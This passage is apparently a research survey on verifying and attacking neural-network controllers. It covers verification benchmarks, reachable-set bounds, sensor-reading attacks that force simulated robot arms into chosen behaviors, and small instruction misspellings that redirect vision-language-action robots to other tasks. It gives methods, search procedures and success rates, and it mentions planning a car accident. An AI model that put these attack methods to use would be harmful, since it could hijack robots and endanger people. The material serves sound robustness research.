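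Many of the ACAS Xu questions now take α,β-CROWN about two seconds or less. When researchers first posed them, some took days and some never finished.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the verifier settled every question about it, though some of those questions let only one pixel vary. The transformers are hard to verify even though they have only two or three layers and each color value may change by only 1/255 of its range. Transformers multiply and normalize quantities that all depend on the input, which makes them harder to bound than ReLU layers. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the transformer questions, also left out those that a basic form of linear relaxation could easily settle.

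The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but some of them could be wrong. The test set leaves out images for which an attack had succeeded, so a mistaken proof could go unnoticed, and the judges rejected ten of ACT's answers in other problem sets.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A reported proof is reliable only if the verifier has no bugs and handles rounding errors correctly. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that each gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Their long-term goal is to require proofs that another program can check.

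A larger perturbation budget also reduces what a verifier can prove, even for networks trained to make proofs easier. On the CIFAR-10 image set, one such network classified 83.5 percent of images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0 percent of images that no change of up to 2/255 per color value would make the classification wrong. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the verifier proved that 35.5 percent would stay correct under changes of that size. On six such networks, 5 percent of 60,000 checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

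### Errors that grow from step to step

Proving where a robot can end up takes more than a bound on one action. In a closed loop, the verifier has to turn a range of states into a range of observations, then a range of actions, then a range of next states, which is the input to the next step. Any overestimate in the range carries over to later steps. If each step makes the range 10 percent too wide and nothing shrinks it again, after 50 steps it is about 117 times as wide as it should be (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117).

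A policy that corrects deviations can limit this growth. The cautious robot from earlier follows x′ = 0.5x − 0.5d, and sensor errors of up to e can never move it farther than e. If the verifier overstates the range by 10 percent at each step, its bound levels off at about 1.22e.

But the verifier benefits from the correction only if it tracks how the action depends on the position. Suppose it instead computes a range for the action and adds this to the range of positions. If the robot is within r of 0, its action is at most 0.5(r + e) in either direction, so the verifier concludes only that its next position is within 1.5r + 0.5e of 0. Starting from 0, the bound after ten steps is about 57e. A robot that settles by itself appears unstable because the calculation includes cases where it is far to the right and moves further right.

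Zonotopes solve this problem for the robot. The position is rβ, with β between −1 and 1, and the action is −0.5rβ − 0.5eγ, with a separate coefficient γ for the new error. Their sum is 0.5rβ − 0.5eγ, which gives the true range.

Another remedy is to treat several steps as one deep network and bound the final state directly. This avoids replacing the set of states with a simple shape after every step, but it makes the calculation larger. Engineers can also divide the set of starting states into smaller pieces, though the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables.

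An engineer can sometimes avoid following the robot step by step by finding a region that no allowed step leaves. A single proof then covers runs of any length. For the cautious robot, the interval from −e to e is such a region, because a position within e of zero leads to a next position within 0.5e + 0.5e = e of zero. The 2026 competition included twelve questions of this kind about nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and three verifiers settled them all. Finding a suitable region is a separate problem, and the region may be much larger than the set of states the robot can reach.

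Step-by-step methods usually allow a new error at every step. If the real error stays constant, as with a badly mounted sensor, their bounds remain valid but include behaviors that only a changing error could produce.

### Controllers that work from images

Limits on how much each pixel can change describe many real disturbances poorly. Tilting a camera slightly can change every pixel, and limits wide enough to allow this would also allow many images that no camera could take. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead describes how objects move in the image. For a two-part robot arm, the angle of the upper part determines how its pixels rotate, and both angles determine where the lower part appears.

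The method starts with a range of states, such as an arm angle between 40 and 45 degrees. It bounds every pixel of each object by linear functions of the object's position and rotation, then combines the objects into one image, accounting for which objects cover others. It uses linear relaxation to turn the bounds on the image into bounds on the controller's actions, and a model of the machine to turn those into a range of next states.

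The researchers tested the method on three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a two-part arm. Each controller was a six-layer network that worked from color images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the image took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arm. Bounding also takes longer as the range of states widens, so loose bounds slow later steps.

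The resulting sets were useful for several steps into the future. To measure how far each set extended beyond the states the system could actually reach, the researchers compared its edges with simulated states. The gap grew with the number of steps in every task, and grew especially fast for the two-part arm with the largest images. Larger images may be harder to bound, but each image size had its own controller, so differences between the controllers could explain part of the effect. Simulated states can also miss the true extremes, in which case the actual excess is smaller than the measured gap.

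These proofs cover a whole range of states and do not rely on samples. They depend on an accurate model of the machine and a scene that divides neatly into known objects, both of which are easier to get in a simulator than in a real kitchen. Estornell and colleagues expect that bounding several steps at once or splitting the problem would tighten the results.

### Training a policy to have a small action set

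Modern robot policies often use large image encoders, and bounds that are computed through many layers become too loose to use. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the encoder out of the calculation and trains the rest of the policy to have tight bounds. In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm has to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close the drawer. The perturbation turns one of the robot's two cameras by up to 1 degree around each of three axes and shifts it by up to 1 millimeter along each.

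The encoder turns the two camera images into 1,024 numbers, and a linear map compresses these to 32. A smaller network combines the 32 numbers with the arm's state and the task, and returns ten steps of seven action values each. To represent the camera error, the researchers let each of the 32 numbers vary by 0.24 in either direction. They chose this value by measuring how much random camera shifts changed the numbers in situations not used for training. In 95 percent of cases, the largest change was no more than about 0.24.

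The researchers use zonotopes to compute a set that provably contains every action the smaller network can produce from this box of inputs. The network updates its internal state by adding a correction computed from that same state, so the researchers use shared coefficients for the state and the correction, as in the calculation for the cautious robot.

Set-based training then makes the width of the final action set part of the training goal. The width is the set's largest half-width in any action value, relative to the size of the normal action. The policy learns to imitate demonstrations while paying a penalty of

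λ · max(0, average width − target),

and λ rises for as long as the average width exceeds the target. Adversarial training, which the researchers used for comparison, penalizes only the worst point that an attack finds in the box. Another comparison method trains the policy to act alike on normal and shifted images.

| Training method | Half-width of the proved action set | Largest deviation an attack found | 99% radius for random camera shifts |
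|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 321 to 691 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.181 to 0.231 |
| Agreement between images | 371 to 693 | 0.62 to 0.75 | 0.186 to 0.220 |
| Adversarial | 171 to 506 | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.114 to 0.173 |
| Set-based | 1.7 to 3.3 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.077 to 0.113 |

The ranges cover three training runs per method. The first two numeric columns are an outer and an inner estimate for the same box. With ordinary training, the outer estimate is typically more than 500 times as wide as the inner one, so the proof is correct but too loose to be useful. With set-based training, the ratio is about 16. Attacks also found much smaller deviations in the policies trained this way, so the training did more than make them easier to analyze.

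The proof covers the box of 32 numbers, but nothing proves that every allowed camera shift stays inside the box. In the three sets of random tests, the box contained the shifts for 100, 76 and 92 percent of starting arrangements. Huang and colleagues therefore add split conformal calibration, a statistical step that works with actual camera images.

The calculation uses 200 starting arrangements of the scene, each with one random camera shift. An arrangement's score is the largest change the shift causes in any movement value across 16 recorded situations. For a 99 percent guarantee, the radius is the 199th smallest of the 200 scores. A new arrangement with a new random shift is equally likely to have any of the 201 possible ranks, so its score is at most the radius with probability at least 199/201, or just over 99 percent. On 100 further arrangements, between 99 and 100 percent of scores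 stayed within the radius.

The guarantee covers only camera shifts drawn at random from the same distribution. A rare shift within the limits may change the action by more than the radius, and someone could deliberately search for one. The guarantee also requires that the new arrangement come from the same source as the 200, and the 99 percent figure is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. The radius is neither an inner nor an outer estimate of the reachable set.

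It also doesn't bound closed-loop behavior. The score compares what the policy would do with and without the shift in the 16 situations, which come from earlier runs with an unshifted camera, so it leaves out deviations that build up as the arm moves into new situations. It also ignores the gripper's open-or-close command, although dropping the bowl at the wrong moment may matter more than a slightly different path.

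A policy that ignored its cameras would have a tiny action set but fail at its task. The researchers therefore accepted only policies that succeeded in at least 85 percent of runs, both with and without camera shifts. On the bowl task, all three set-based policies passed, while one of the three adversarial ones failed. In a broader test with ten tasks and one training run each, set-based policies passed on three tasks and ordinarily trained policies passed on one. But on a task with soup and sauce, the success rate without camera shifts fell from 60 to 30 percent. When the researchers applied the method to all 1,024 numbers instead of 32, the action sets were small, but no policy succeeded in more than half of its runs.

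### The largest change a policy can tolerate

An engineer can also fix a requirement and look for the largest budget under which it is guaranteed to hold, rather than fixing the budget and bounding the behavior. For the robot at 0.7 with a threshold at 1, the requirement "never goes right" holds for reading errors of up to 0.3.

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, solve this problem for agents with a finite number of states and noisy sensors. An observation model gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The researchers let the real probabilities deviate from this model by up to δ and look for the largest δ at which the policy's expected reward is certain to stay above a chosen threshold.

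Suppose a rover's sensor detects obstacles 95 percent of the time, and the rover stops whenever it detects one. If it has to stop at a single obstacle at least 90 percent of the time, δ can be at most 0.05. If it has to stop at all of ten obstacles at least half the time, each detection needs a probability of about 0.933, so δ can be at most 0.017.

Real problems need a search over δ. The search is simple because a larger δ allows every change that a smaller one does, so the worst-case reward can never rise as δ grows. The algorithm tries a value in the middle of the possible range, checks whether the worst-case reward still meets the threshold, and discards half of the range. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size.

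The result depends on whether the deviation may change during a run. In the "sticky" version, the sensor has one wrong model throughout, like a camera with a fixed calibration error. In the "non-sticky" version, the deviation can depend on everything that has happened in the run, as if an attacker were adapting it. The non-sticky version gives the attacker more power but is easier to analyze. For a policy with finite memory, Kraske and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider deviations that depend on the policy's memory state instead of the full history, and the calculation then takes polynomial time. The sticky version can take exponential time, because the same deviation has to apply in every situation. The non-sticky version also allows deviations that never change, so any δ that is safe in the non-sticky version is safe in the sticky one.

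The programs handle problems with tens of thousands of states. The formal guarantee assumes exact calculations of the expected reward, while the programs use close approximations. Although the method concerns expected reward, an engineer could apply it to a particular behavior by rewarding only runs that avoid that behavior. The threshold would then limit how likely a sensor deviation can make the behavior.

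### What remains unproved for language models

No method yet gives a proved outer estimate of what a large language model can write when someone edits its prompt, unless the possible edits are few enough to try them all. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 50,257 runs show everything that one added token in a fixed position can do. Two added tokens would take about 2.5 billion runs, and three would take more than 10¹⁴. The theorem from Bhargava and colleagues mentioned earlier doesn't require trying every edit, but it covers only one self-attention layer.

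The text problems in the verification competition are much smaller. They use classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers. Each problem uses the smallest box in 30 dimensions that contains the converted versions of a set of generated rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions about such boxes, proving in 418 cases that no point in the box changes the classifier's answer and finding such a point in the other 662. But each box is built only from the generated rewordings, so another rewording may lie outside it, where the proof does not apply. A point inside the box that changes the answer may also not correspond to any sentence.

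*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to a complete language model. It tests whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent an eight-token text change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 percent of 50 samples. Replacing a word would normally change these numbers far more. The certificates are also not proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 certified 54 percent, but some of those certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 removed all the errors seen in testing.

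Even a sound version for larger changes would bound only one token. A language model adds each token to its input before producing the next, so whenever the bounds allow two different tokens, the verifier has to follow both continuations. With two possibilities at each position, there are about a million possible texts after 20 tokens.

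## Altering a controller's sensor readings to impose a chosen behavior

A targeted attack can show that a behavior is reachable even when a policy is too large for the proofs in the previous section. The attacker searches for false sensor readings, within the budget, that make the agent carry out the chosen behavior. If the search succeeds, the behavior is added to the inner estimate of the reachable set, but a failed search doesn't show that the behavior is unreachable. Researchers have mostly tested these attacks on simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

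### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a reward, and a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Zhang and colleagues introduced a state-adversarial version, which adds the set B(s) of allowed false readings described earlier. At each step the attacker picks a reading ŝ from B(s) and the agent acts on it, but the attacker does not alter the true state s.

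*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes altered sensor readings from robust Markov decision processes, in which the world may behave worse than expected, as when a floor is unusually slippery. Altered readings leave the floor unchanged but make the robot misjudge its position. An attacker can therefore only trigger actions that the policy would choose for some allowed reading. If the policy keeps the gripper shut for every reading in B(s), no attack can open it in state s.

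Let π(a | ŝ) be the probability that the agent chooses action a when it reads ŝ, and ν(ŝ | s) the probability that the attacker shows ŝ in state s. Together they act as a single composite policy:

(π∘ν)(a | s) = Σ ν(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ), summed over the readings ŝ in B(s).

The robot from earlier stands at 0.7 and goes right when its reading exceeds 1. If the attacker shows it 1.1 half the time and its true position otherwise, the composite policy goes right with probability one half, even though the robot's own policy is deterministic. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise treats an attacked agent as an agent with a different policy.

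The attacker can produce any mixture of the action choices that the agent makes on allowed readings. It can exactly impose another policy only if that policy's choice is one of these mixtures in every state the agent visits.

### Lowering reward, luring and imposing a policy

Most attacks on sensor readings aim to lower the agent's reward, and some do this by inducing particular actions. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), the attacker picks one member of a team of agents and an action for it that would hurt the team's performance, then looks for a false reading that triggers this action. A successful attack of this kind shows that the agent can be made to produce the harmful behavior the search found, but doesn't show whether it can be made to produce any other behavior.

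Other attacks lure the agent to an end state chosen in advance. Yamabe and colleagues trace this idea to work from 2017, in which the attacker plans a sequence of actions that leads to the end state and then creates a false reading for each action. If the readout map returns the end state, each successful attack adds the chosen state to the inner estimate.

A behavior-targeted attack imposes a whole target policy, so it also determines how the agent reaches the end state. An attacker could use one to plan a car accident at a particular time and place. The attack may even raise the agent's reward. Yamabe and colleagues tested three simulated walking robots that they had trained to earn only moderate rewards, as an engineer might limit a car's speed for safety. The attack made the robots move faster, which raised their scores from 3,027 to 4,423, from 2,178 to 3,602 and from 1,405 to 3,198.

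### Making the agent part of the attacker's environment

The attacker wants the composite policy to match a target policy, so the task is to find the ν that minimizes

D(π∘ν, π_target),

where D measures how much the behavior of two policies differs. Yamabe and colleagues estimate this difference from recordings of the target behavior. A neural network called a discriminator learns to tell the recordings from what the deceived agent does. The attacker earns reward whenever the discriminator mistakes the agent's behavior for the recorded one, and the two train in alternation.

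A direct way to improve the attack would be to calculate how the agent's action changes with each reading, but this requires the agent's weights. Yamabe and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the agent as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's "action" is the false reading ŝ, and the next state follows with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a.

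This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the attacker can use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. These algorithms need only examples of what happens after each choice. For the robot at 0.7, the attacker would find that readings up to 1 leave it in place and higher readings move it right, without seeing the robot's rule.

Zhang and colleagues used the same construction for attacks that lower reward. Yamabe and colleagues replace the agent's negated reward with the discriminator's score and prove that the best attack in the new decision process also best matches the target. They call their method the Behavior Imitation Attack.

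The attacker sees the agent's readings and actions in the "black-box" form of the attack, but only the readings in the "no-box" form, where the discriminator compares how the state changes from one step to the next. Both forms require the attacker to run the agent many times during training, and training took about six hours per attack on an Nvidia H100 processor. An agent that anyone can run is therefore exposed even if its weights are secret.

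### Ten target behaviors for a robot arm

Yamabe and colleagues ran their main experiments in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm's policy takes 39 readings as input and outputs four numbers. Each policy had learned one task, such as opening a window, and the attack had to make it do the opposite. Five pairs of opposite tasks gave ten targets, each for a different policy. The attack could change each reading by up to 0.3 times that reading's standard deviation.

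The attacker had 20 recordings of each target behavior, though in further tests four worked almost as well. The researchers compared this attack with random noise and with a step-by-step attack, which uses the arm controller's weights to bring each action as close as possible to the target policy's action. They also trained an attacker directly on the reward for the target task. The table gives the share of 50 episodes in which the arm completed the target task.

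| Imposed behavior | Random noise | Step by step | Trained on target reward | Imitation, black-box | Imitation, no-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 0% | 8% | 100% | 72% | 74% |
| Open window | 0% | 8% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Close drawer | 22% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| Open faucet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
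| Press handle | 2% | 16% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pull handle | 0% | 6% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Lock door | 0% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Unlock door | 0% | 0% | 68% | 64% | 62% |

Although the step-by-step attack had the arm's weights, it averaged 11 percent, compared with 58 percent for black-box imitation. It treats each step separately, so it cannot allow a poor match at one step to bring the arm into a state where the next actions are easier to control. At several points in a run, it found no reading that brought the arm's action close to the target's. In some tasks it remained weaker than imitation even when its budget was raised more than 30-fold, to 10.

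The number of behaviors that count as reachable depends on how often an attack must succeed. At least one attack succeeded in one or more episodes for nine of the ten target behaviors, in at least half of the episodes for seven, and in at least 90 percent for four. Yamabe and colleagues found that attacks with small budgets succeeded completely in some episodes and failed completely in others, which suggests that the arm's starting position matters a great deal.

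They also tested four of the arms with weaker versions of the target behavior, which gives a rough measure of how well the attack can match a chosen level of skill. The attack could make the arm that had learned to open a window imitate window closing at several levels of skill. When the target behaviors scored 803, 3,389 and 4,543 on the closing task, the attacked arm scored 777, 3,298 and 3,962. For window opening, targets of 461, 2,076 and 4,508 led to scores of 358, 585 and 566. The attack could therefore impose a weak attempt at opening the window but almost never a successful one. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the difficult targets require states and actions too far from the arm's normal behavior.

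### A limit on the attacker's gain for every target

A defender usually doesn't know which behavior an attacker will choose. Yamabe and colleagues therefore derive a limit that holds for all targets. Suppose a target reward, never larger than R̄ in size, measures how well the agent's behavior suits the attacker. Let G be the increase in this reward that the attack causes, averaged over the run with weights that shrink by a factor of γ at each step. Let kₜ measure how much the false readings change the agent's action probabilities at step t, averaged over the states of an ordinary run. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are the same.) Then

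G² ≤ 2R̄² · Σ γᵗkₜ / (1 − γ), summed over all steps t.

The limit depends on the target behavior only through R̄, so it is the same for any behavior with the same maximum reward. If the reward is 1 while the agent shows a certain behavior and 0 otherwise, G is the extra share of the weighted time that an attack can make the agent spend on that behavior.

Early steps count most because a changed action affects every later state. The steps from t onward carry γᵗ of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, a change in the agent's response at step 100 counts 37 percent as much as one at the start of the run, and a change at step 300 counts 5 percent as much.

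The limit is too loose to certify much. If the target reward lies between 0 and 1, G can never exceed 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and the same k at every step, that requires k to be less than 0.00005. For a policy without randomness, k is infinite wherever a false reading changes the action, so the formula gives no useful limit. The limit is mainly useful for guiding training.

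### Time-discounted robust training

The formula suggests making the policy respond less to changes in its readings, especially early in a run. Yamabe and colleagues do this by adding a penalty during training:

λ · Σ γᵗ · (largest change in action probabilities that any reading in B(sₜ) can cause).

They bound the largest change with the kind of linear relaxation that neural-network verifiers use. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used this penalty without the factor γᵗ, so it smoothed the policy equally at every step. Discounting the penalty leaves the policy freer to react later in the run, when an arm may need to make precise corrections near an object.

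With λ = 0.3 for both methods, time-discounted training outperformed uniform smoothing on all ten of the arms' own tasks, by 28.2 percent on average. Yamabe and colleagues describe the two methods as similarly robust, which is true for eight of the tasks, where the average performance gain was 18.9 percent, but not for the other two. When the target was closing a drawer, the best attack scored 4,860 against the time-discounted policy, 4,760 against an undefended one and only 4 against the uniformly smoothed one. The uniformly smoothed arm had lost more than half of its normal performance, so this task also had the largest performance gain, 96.5 percent. When the target was pressing a handle, the paper's summary lists 1,928 as the best attack score against time-discounted training, but its full results include an attack that scored 4,067, close to the 4,726 for an undefended arm.

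Adversarial training, in which an agent practices against an attacker who lowers its reward, gave much less protection. An agent trained this way can remain vulnerable to attackers with other aims. The best score for imposed window closing fell only from 4,505 to 4,270, and the best score for imposed faucet opening rose from 3,031 to 4,383.

### Learning the target from preferences

Recordings of the target behavior are hard to get if no robot has ever performed it. *RAT* instead lets a person specify the behavior by choosing the better of two short clips, over many pairs. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and a new policy, called the intention policy, learns to maximize the predicted reward. The attacker then learns to produce false readings that make the agent act like the intention policy. A weighting function emphasizes the states that matter most for success. Unlike the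 Behavior Imitation Attack, this method requires access to the agent's network weights.

The researchers tested the method on eight Meta-World tasks with two kinds of target. The arm had to either move an object to a place far from the intended one or do the opposite of what it had learned. A program with access to the target's true reward, rather than a person, made the 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons for each task. With a budget of 0.1, success rates for the 16 targets ranged from 72.5 to 99 percent and averaged 88 percent.

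An inner estimate depends strongly on the search method. The researchers also trained attackers directly on the true target reward, using the same agents and budget. These attackers succeeded at least half the time on only two of the eight opposite behaviors, while *RAT* did so on all eight. In four further tests, removing *RAT*'s intention policy cut its success rate from 81–99 percent to 0–22 percent.

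No attack in the experiments of Yamabe and colleagues could open the drawer, but *RAT* made drawer-opening arms close drawers and drawer-closing arms open them, in at least 85 percent of episodes in each case. The arms had learned with different algorithms, and the two budgets may not use the same scale, so we can't use the results to rank the attacks. But they show that a target can look unreachable for one agent and easy for another that does the same job.

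*RAT* also imposed more unusual behaviors on two simulated walking robots controlled by Decision Transformers, policies that predict actions from the preceding sequence of events. One robot ran backward or did a push-up, and the other balanced on one foot or seemed to dance with a leg raised. The researchers show these four behaviors in pictures but give no success rates.

### Attacks from recordings of safe behavior

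In some cases an attacker may not need to run the agent before the attack. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, study controllers that learned to respect safety limits, such as a maximum speed. The attacker's only information about the controller is 20 recordings of safe behavior, but the attack also requires a simulator of the task and its reward.

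The attacker first trains a substitute policy in the simulator. A second model learns to predict the next reading from the current reading and action, and a third gives high scores to states that are typical of the substitute policy but not of the safe recordings. During the attack, the attacker looks for a false reading that would lead the substitute into a high-scoring state, then feeds it to the real controller. The method works only if the real controller responds much as the substitute does.

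Fan and colleagues tested an attack on five simulated controllers, using three budgets for each. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the attack caused more safety violations than random noise. At the largest budget for a simulated car, speed violations rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per run, while task reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. In the other three, random noise caused more violations, so the attack had missed worse behavior that was within reach.

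The researchers also attacked a small physical robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of five runs under random noise. The attack changed the numbers that the robot's software uses to summarize the camera image, along with the values for its speed and turning rate. It therefore represents an attacker who has broken into the robot's software, rather than one who tampers with the scene in front of the camera.

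Keeping recordings of a controller secret may not help much. In simulation, recordings of a different controller for the same task worked about as well, and the median ratio between the numbers of violations was 1.03. The defense results also agree with those of Yamabe and colleagues. On one driving task, a form of smoothing cut violations from 96.8 to 0.8 per run, while three kinds of training with perturbed readings left between 65 and 72. Safer controllers can again perform worse at their task. On a drone task, those with smoothing earned about half the normal reward.

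This attack makes violations more frequent, but the attacker doesn't choose in advance which one happens or when. If the list of behaviors has only the entries "stays within the limits" and "breaks a limit", the attack shows that the second is reachable. It provides no evidence about which entries in a more detailed list are reachable.

### Why these successes don't measure coverage

To estimate coverage, a researcher needs a list of behaviors and a result for each on the same agent. The three studies tried few target behaviors and spread them over many agents.

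| Study | Chosen targets in the main tests | Chosen targets per agent | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamabe and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 0 to 100% with the black-box attack |
| *RAT* | 16 | 2 | 72.5 to 99% |
| Fan and colleagues | 0 | 0 | more violations than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations |

If ten arms are each tested with one target behavior and seven tests succeed, the 70 percent success rate is not the share of any one arm's possible behaviors that can be reached. Each arm's measured coverage can only be 0 or 100 percent, because only one target was tried on it.

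The targets are also not a representative sample. Yamabe and colleagues chose benchmark tasks that robot arms are known to be able to perform, each involving the same object as the arm's original task. The tests don't show whether an arm that can be made to close a window against its training could also be made to throw an object or stay still at a chosen moment, or whether those behaviors would be easier to impose.

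Failed attacks are even harder to interpret. Yamabe and colleagues attacked moderately good agents that navigate small mazes using images, trying to make them much better. Each color value could change by up to 3/255 of its range. On the smaller maze, the target score was 0.96. The agents scored 0.37 without an attack, 0.48 under the imitation attack, and 0.92 under an attack that used the agent's weights and had the same budget. The behavior was therefore reachable, although it would have looked unreachable from the imitation attack alone. That attack failed because images give the attacker so many values to choose.

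A proper estimate of coverage would require testing one fixed agent on a list of behaviors chosen in advance, with the same budget for each behavior and separate results for each starting position. The Behavior Imitation Attack takes about six hours to train per target, so 100 behaviors would take about 25 days on one processor, and the result would still be only an inner estimate.

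## Small edits to a robot's written instruction

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, replans after every movement, while SmolVLA plans 50 movements at a time and carries out 10 before replanning. Both use the same instruction each time they plan, so someone who changes a few letters before the start can influence the whole episode. By contrast, the sensor attacks in the previous section needed a new false reading at every step.

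Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested whether a small edit to the instruction can make a robot complete a different task that an attacker chose in advance. In their main example, the robot is supposed to put a bowl on a stove. The attacker changes "stove" to "staove", and the robot puts the bowl on a plate.

### Which edits count

An attacker who could rewrite the instruction freely would ask for the plate. The researchers therefore allow at most 12 character edits, where each inserted, deleted or replaced character counts as one. The edited instruction must be readable and must not name the target, even by a synonym or a misspelling. The researchers also forbid phrases that override the command, such as "ignore" or "instead".

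The edited text must also still describe the original task, which three automatic tests check. First, after spell correction, its verb, object, spatial relation and destination must match those of the original. Second, the original command must be the closest match to the edited text among the robot's known commands. Third, a language model must classify both texts as describing the same task. Adding "carefully" to the end passes these tests, while changing "bowl" to "cup" does not.

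An attack succeeds only if the original task fails and the final scene shows the chosen target. If the robot drops the bowl on the floor, both the task and the attack have failed.

### How action errors add up

Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a bound on how far a robot with an edited instruction can drift from a run that reaches the target. Let sₖ be the state at planning round k under the edited instruction, and s*ₖ the state in the successful reference run. Both runs start in the same state. Let δₖ be the distance between sₖ and s*ₖ, and εₖ the difference between the actions that the edited instruction and the reference policy would produce in state sₖ.

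The derivation assumes three limits on sensitivity. A one-unit difference in the state changes the next state by at most Lₛ, and a one-unit difference in the action changes the next state by at most Lᵤ. A one-unit difference in the state changes the reference policy's action by at most L*.

The actions in the two runs differ for two reasons. The edited instruction produces a different action in the same state, which contributes εₖ, and the two runs are in different states, which contributes at most L*δₖ. Therefore

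δₖ₊₁ ≤ Lₛδₖ + Lᵤ(εₖ + L*δₖ) = αδₖ + Lᵤεₖ, with α = Lₛ + LᵤL*.

Since δ₀ = 0, applying this K times gives

δ_K ≤ Lᵤ · Σ α^(K−1−k) εₖ, summed over k from 0 to K − 1.

Suppose Lᵤ is 1 and the action is off by 1 millimeter in each of 20 rounds. The final position is off by at most 9 millimeters if α is 0.9, 20 millimeters if α is 1, and 57 millimeters if α is 1.1. When α is 1.1, an error in the first round can shift the final position about six times as far as an equal error in the last round.

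If the reference run ends well inside the target region, a small enough δ_K guarantees that the run with the edited instruction also reaches the target. In principle, the bound could therefore prove that a behavior is reachable, but not that it is unreachable, because an edit may succeed even when the bound is large.

The bound is too loose to prove much in practice. It adds the two sensitivities even when a correction opposes the offset, so it gives α = 1.5 for the cautious robot on a track, the same overestimate as the earlier interval calculation. Contact also requires a large Lₛ, because a millimeter can determine whether a gripper catches the rim of a bowl. The researchers do not estimate the constants for any robot, and they evaluate every attack by running it.

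### Searching on the states an edit creates

The bound is still useful for designing a search. Since εₖ is the action error in the states the robot reaches under the edited instruction, the search should test each edit in those states.

The search starts with two runs, one under the original instruction and one under a plain request for the target. For every image it collects, it computes what the same model would do under each instruction. It then generates up to 512 edits, discards those that break the rules, and ranks the rest by how closely the model's actions under each edit match its actions under the target request. It tests each of the top 16 in a full run of the robot. It adds images from up to four of these runs to the collection and repeats the process for up to eight rounds. Once an edit works, the search removes every change that the edit doesn't need to keep working.

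The method requires running the model many times but doesn't require access to its weights. On one model, π0.5, random edits within the rules succeeded in 11.7 percent of cases, and a search that scored edits on a fixed set of images succeeded in 54.8 percent. The full method succeeded in 95.1 percent, compared with 79.3 percent when the researchers removed only the step that adds new images.

The full method reportedly needed 41.6 model queries per success, compared with 1,846 for random edits. The lower number doesn't fit the paper's definition, which counts queries for the two preliminary runs and for the comparison actions for their images. Those queries alone would exceed 41.6 unless each run lasted only about three rounds of planning. The counts may still be useful for comparing the methods.

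As separate evidence, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, train a small change to the camera image meant to make the robot perform a different task. On one model, training with fixed examples gave 43.6 percent success. Updating the examples to match the states that the attack produced raised this to 58.4 percent. Concentrating on the point where the robot stopped making progress, while preserving its earlier steps, raised it to 89.2 percent.

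### Results on nine models

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested nine models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The tasks fall into four groups, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

| Model | Plain request reaches the target | Edited instruction succeeds | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.7% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | 92.6% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 82.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
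| SmolVLA | 85.4% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 82.1% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| Octo | 70.8% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

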